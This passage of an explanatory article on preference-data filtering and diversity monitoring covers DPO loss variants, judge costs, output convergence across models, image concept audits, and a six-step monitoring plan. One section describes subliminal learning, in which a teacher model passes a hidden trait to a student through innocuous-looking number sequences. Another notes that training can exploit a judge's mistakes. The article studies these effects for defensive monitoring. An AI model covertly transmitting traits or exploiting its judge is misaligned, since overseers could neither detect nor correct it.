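CAPS did better on all four tests, but the two datasets also contain different questions and answers. Some of the CAPS answers came from a model with 235 billion parameters, which might explain part of the large gain in creative writing. In a more controlled test with criteria from only 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 3,000 CAPS pairs matched 5,000 original pairs on IFBench, and 6,500 CAPS pairs slightly outperformed 10,000 original pairs. Adding more CAPS pairs brought almost no further gain.

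Filtering this strict is expensive. For medical questions, the pipeline generated about 896,000 answers and made 5.4 million judge calls to obtain roughly 2,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents per pair. That is close to Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 for a human-labelled pair, and far above their estimate of one or two cents for their own synthetic pairs. The 2,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 41.53 to 45.30, while the full HelpSteer3 dataset raised it to 45.19.

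### Dropping pairs or tolerating wrong labels

Developers can also keep every pair and change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed a cautious loss that assumes a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. It has the same form as CREAM's loss, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of the measured consistency rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. This limits how far the model can move in the wrong direction when it memorises a mislabelled pair.

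If 20% of the labels in a large group of similar pairs really are wrong, the cautious loss understates the preference. It settles at $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$, or 68%, whereas ordinary DPO already settles at 80% on average.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the errors by subtracting the loss on the reversed label, where the cautious loss adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

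If labels are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss equals the loss on correct labels. But at $\varepsilon=0.2$, each pair's first update is 1.67 times as large as in ordinary DPO, even if the pair is mislabelled. The loss on a single pair also has no minimum, a weakness it shares with DeDPO. The developer must supply the error rate for this method, whereas DeDPO measures the judge's errors on human-labelled pairs. Neither loss corrects a systematic bias, because both assume errors are random.

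Tolerance and dropping also treat uncertain pairs differently. If two equally reliable judges disagree about a pair, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the cautious loss trains the model to treat the answers as equally good. That is right for a true tie, but wrong if one answer is much better and the judges failed to establish which. Dropping the pair doesn't change the model's preference. Softer labels also don't fix pairs in which both outputs are poor or differ in the wrong feature.

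Some losses make wrong labels more harmful. Bolliger and Jäger require a wider margin when a conflict between instructions is more serious. They subtract an offset from the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$, ranging from 0.3 for the mildest conflicts to 4.8 for the most serious. When that quantity is 3 before any offset is subtracted, a pair's update has a weight of 0.05 in ordinary DPO and 0.86 with an offset of 4.8. A wrong label on a pair with a large offset therefore has a strong influence for much longer, so checking those pairs is especially important.

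### Few filters have faced a random subset

A filter makes a dataset smaller as well as cleaner, and often changes how long training lasts. To test whether the selection itself helps, a developer needs to compare the filtered pairs with a random subset of the same size. Feng and colleagues did this for generated summaries and found that some plausible judges selected no better than chance. The evidence for most newer pipelines is weaker. The main results from Cardoso and colleagues compare models before and after DPO, and those from Huang and colleagues compare their whole method with other kinds of training, so neither set of results isolates the filter's effect.

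Wang and colleagues come closer. They selected pairs from the same pool of answers in several ways and trained Qwen3-8B on each selection, but they don't state whether the random selection had the same number of pairs as the others. PLawBench tests Chinese legal practice.

| Selection of pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| no preference training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| random pairs, no judge | 29.67 | 33.39 |
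| blind judge only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| criterion judge only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| CAPS without the attribution ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| CAPS without the ratio or the activation test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Selection clearly mattered for law, where random pairs lowered the score by almost 8 points and full CAPS raised it by 6.6. Most of that gain remained without the two tests that distinguish CAPS from simpler pipelines, so the basic score rules and the statutes that supplied the criteria may account for most of the improvement.

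On IFBench, the two tests seem to account for more of the gain, but random pairs also raised the score by 4 points, even though no judge had picked the winning answers. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 4 points is 12 prompts, and full CAPS beat the blind judge alone by 10 prompts. Each result comes from one training run. Repeating the random selection several times would show how much scores vary by chance, without any judge calls.

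## Can drift be seen across a whole dataset or over several rounds?

A filter that checks pairs one at a time can't show how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose a chatbot's hobby suggestions fall into ten equally common kinds, such as sports, music and gardening. After a round of training, 55% of its suggestions are for gardening and the other nine kinds have shrunk to 5% each. Every answer may still be sensible, so a person reading them one by one would find nothing to remove.

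Entropy makes the change visible. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Ten equally common kinds have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. After training, the entropy is $0.55\times0.86+9\times0.05\times4.32$, or about 2.42 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of kinds, which is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy.

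The table compares several measures of the same change, assuming that a judge scores gardening answers 8 and all others 7. The assumed embedding similarity between two answers is 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0.7 otherwise.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 2.42 bits |
| Effective number of kinds | 10 | 5.4 |
| Average similarity between two answers | 0.72 | 0.77 |
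| Kinds present in 1,000 answers | 10 | 10 |
| Mean judge score | 7.1 | 7.55 |

A developer who watched only the mean score would think the round had gone well.

In preference data, the chosen and rejected outputs need to be counted separately. If gardening makes up 55% of both, the pairs don't favour it overall. But if it makes up 55% of the chosen outputs and 10% of the rejected ones, DPO will probably make it more common, even if every preference judgment is defensible.

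### Measuring variety in text

Entropy depends on how somebody sorts the answers into kinds, but not on which kind has grown. It would be the same if the answers that became more common were about gambling. Rare answers also have little effect on it. If an extra kind, such as advice to see a doctor, made up 0.1% of the answers before training, losing it would lower the entropy by less than 0.01 bits. Small samples make entropy look too low, so comparisons need equal numbers of answers.

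A developer who uses embeddings can skip the sorting and average the similarity or distance between them. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) used this approach on pairs that base models had generated for their own alignment. The models answered each query once as a helpful agent and once as a harmful one. A reward model preferred the helpful answer in only about 56% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model and task.

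As the number of generated samples grew, the embeddings moved closer together, the helpful answers' average reward fell, and the difference between helpful and harmful answers became less clear. Adila and colleagues conclude that generating such data on the scale DPO needs would probably be counterproductive.

The result is an early warning about self-generated data, but it doesn't show drift over several rounds, because the model never changed. It is also hard to explain. Independent samples from a frozen model should have the same expected distance and reward however many there are, so the later samples must have differed from the earlier ones, perhaps in their prompts.

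A developer can estimate a model's divergence from the reference model by comparing their probabilities, without sorting outputs into kinds or using embeddings. The divergence over the ten kinds of hobby is 0.90 bits after training. But useful changes also raise divergence. If a chatbot stops giving a wrong answer that used to make up 20% of its output, and its other answers become proportionally more common, the divergence is 0.32 bits.

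The penalty in preference training also uses this measure in the direction that barely changes when the model loses an answer. If an answer with a 1% probability disappears entirely, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is under 0.02 bits, while the divergence of the reference from the trained model is infinite.

### When different models give similar answers

Sampling from several models, as UltraFeedback's developers did, seems an easy way to make preference data more varied, but it helps less if the models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and each model answered every request 50 times.

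Among the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These figures need to be compared with a baseline. Randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-request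 pairs scored above 0.8. The models' answers do converge, but much less than the comparison with answers to different requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the metaphors, but 1.9 across the 617 answers that gave only one. Much of the apparent variety came from a few models that offered the user a list to choose from.

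Measures can diverge even more when the prompt changes. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank of their pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the embeddings use. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance, so much of the new variety may have been in wording.

Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether the models use the metaphor too often.

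Models that can process images also share biases. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favoured option C even when the letter was irrelevant to the choice. A second judge with the same bias would not reveal the error.

### When people also prefer the typical answer

The most direct way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with new human ones. Suppose a judge prefers the new model's answers to the old model's in 70% of comparisons, while people prefer them in 55%. If this 15-point gap was only 5 points after the previous round, training is probably exploiting the judge's mistakes.

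The gap between human and model scores can vary by type of answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality and among answers people disagreed on. The weaker correlation among answers of similar quality is partly a statistical effect, because leaving out the best and worst answers lowers a correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size.

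*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some of the judges' biases to their training data, where superficial features distinguish chosen from rejected answers. Reward models' average miscalibration fell by 6.9% when the training data also included pairs in which the answer with the biased feature was rejected.

A gap of zero doesn't rule out drift, however, because people may share the judge's taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward behind a human verdict as

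$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The base model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If predictable text is also clearer, some of this "bias" is a preference for better writing.

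Putting the biased reward into the ideal solution of penalised training gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and answers of equal quality no longer keep their original proportions. Suppose one kind of joke makes up 20% of the reference model's output and eight equally good kinds make up 10% each. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the first kind's share grows to 33%. If $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, it grows to 93%.

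The larger figure is only an illustration, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated $\alpha$ from average log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The formula has the same form as Fu and colleagues' model of self-rewarding, except that here the bias towards probable answers comes from people, so more human labels would not remove it.

The paper is named after its remedy, which changes the prompt instead of the model. For example, a user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Many answers that seem to have vanished are therefore still available, and a developer can use such prompts to check whether a missing answer has been lost or only suppressed.

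This success doesn't show that typicality bias is the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the problem to a defect in how these models draw a single answer, and links that defect to instruction training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists another proposed cause, sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model was already likely to give.

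*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell during preference training with DPO. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. This is not always a fault, since many of the questions have one right answer.

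### Coverage and concepts in images

For images, recall measures coverage but not proportions. If one style grows from 10% to 55% of the output and nine others fall to 5% each, a sample of 1,000 images still contains about 50 in each of the smaller styles, so recall may barely change. The Fréchet Inception Distance responds to proportions, but it combines them with image quality in one number, so it can improve even as variety falls. Both measures require real images that represent what the generator should produce.

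Counting what the images show gives results that are easier to interpret. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, used an object detector to list the concepts in each image, then calculated three statistics. Frequency is the share of images that contain a concept, and co-occurrence is the share that contain two particular concepts together. Stability compares how much a concept's frequency varies between prompts with its overall frequency:

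$$\mathrm{CV}(c)=\frac{\sigma_c}{P(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the frequency of concept $c$ and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of its frequency across prompts. A low CV means that the concept appears regardless of the prompt, and a high CV means that particular prompts trigger it. If a generator learned to put golden lighting in every portrait, the concept would have a high frequency and a low CV.

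In one test, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for images of people jogging, sprinting or running. About 60% of the jogging images showed women, and about 80% of the running images showed men. In another test, nearly every image of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. Each image could be a good response to its prompt, and the problem is visible only when the images are counted.

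Abdel Magid and colleagues applied the same method to Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. They drew ten samples of 1,000 prompts with the images that users had preferred, and examined the concepts that appeared alongside "girl" and "woman". They found pornography, sexualised images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material.

The prompts in their published examples did not ask for nudity. Pick-a-Pic's developers had filtered the data with a list of forbidden words, which can't catch content that a generator adds unprompted. They took the dataset offline after learning of the findings. The people who chose these images genuinely preferred them, so human labelling alone had not made the data safe.

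An audit of a synthetic copy of ImageNet found that the generator had depicted the wrong subject for some categories. For "turnstile", it produced pictures of a band called Turnstile, and for "redbone", a breed of dog, it produced people. An unexpected combination of concepts, including dreadlocks, masks and skis, drew attention to several such categories.

Results like these depend on the detector. When Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated an earlier study of images of professions, their method found women in 19.6% of the images, while the original method found them in 31.6%. A developer who switches detectors between rounds could mistake a difference of this size for drift.

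### Traits that the data does not reveal

These measures can't reveal a trait that leaves no recognisable trace in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design and tests when the effect occurs.

Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and train a student model on the remaining sequences without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then name cats much more often than it did before training.

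Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Self-rewarding and other on-policy methods meet this condition, since the trained model learns from its own outputs or those of a closely related model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1.

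They also found that the transfer was fragile. They had trained the open models with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how much it can learn. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one experiment, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

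Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on a trait. This conclusion is well supported for the open models they tested but less certain for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers who use LoRA face the risk whether or not it is an artefact.

All these students learned by imitation, so the experiments don't establish how easily preference pairs would transmit a trait. They do show that removing every visible reference to a trait may not be enough to prevent its transmission. A developer also has to test the trained model on subjects absent from the data, using the system prompt from training.

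### A monitoring plan for one round

The following plan is a synthesis of these measures, and none of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that will not enter the training data, including many with several good answers. Keep the sampling settings, detector and labelling instructions the same in every round.
2. Count the kinds of output among all candidates, the chosen outputs and the rejected ones. A style that makes up 20% of the candidates but 40% of the chosen images will probably grow. For images, also count combinations of concepts, and have people look at the images behind any surprising result.
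3. After training, draw equal numbers of outputs from the original model, the previous model and the new one. Compare their entropy, the share of the most common kind and the similarity of their embeddings. Add precision and recall for images. For text, also ask for several answers with probabilities, to see whether a missing kind is still available.
4. Measure divergence from the original model, not only from the previous round's model. With language models, also check how probable the new model finds answers saved from the original, which can reveal lost answers that the usual divergence barely registers.
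5. Have people compare outputs from the new and previous models without knowing which is which, and subtract their preference rate from the judge's. With 400 comparisons, the human rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Also show people ten outputs from each model at a time, because they can't notice repetition in a single pair.
6. Ask questions unrelated to the training data, both with and without the system prompt used in training.

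For text, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking response entropy, the proportion of unique word sequences and the spread of reward scores. It treats a fall in all three together as a sign that the model is collapsing. A successful round of training could also lower all three by removing varied bad answers, so people should examine what disappeared before reversing the training.

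To separate drift from chance, a developer can measure the same model twice with fresh samples and see how much the results differ. Rare outputs need large samples. An answer with a 1% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 samples, but it takes thousands to detect that its probability has halved.
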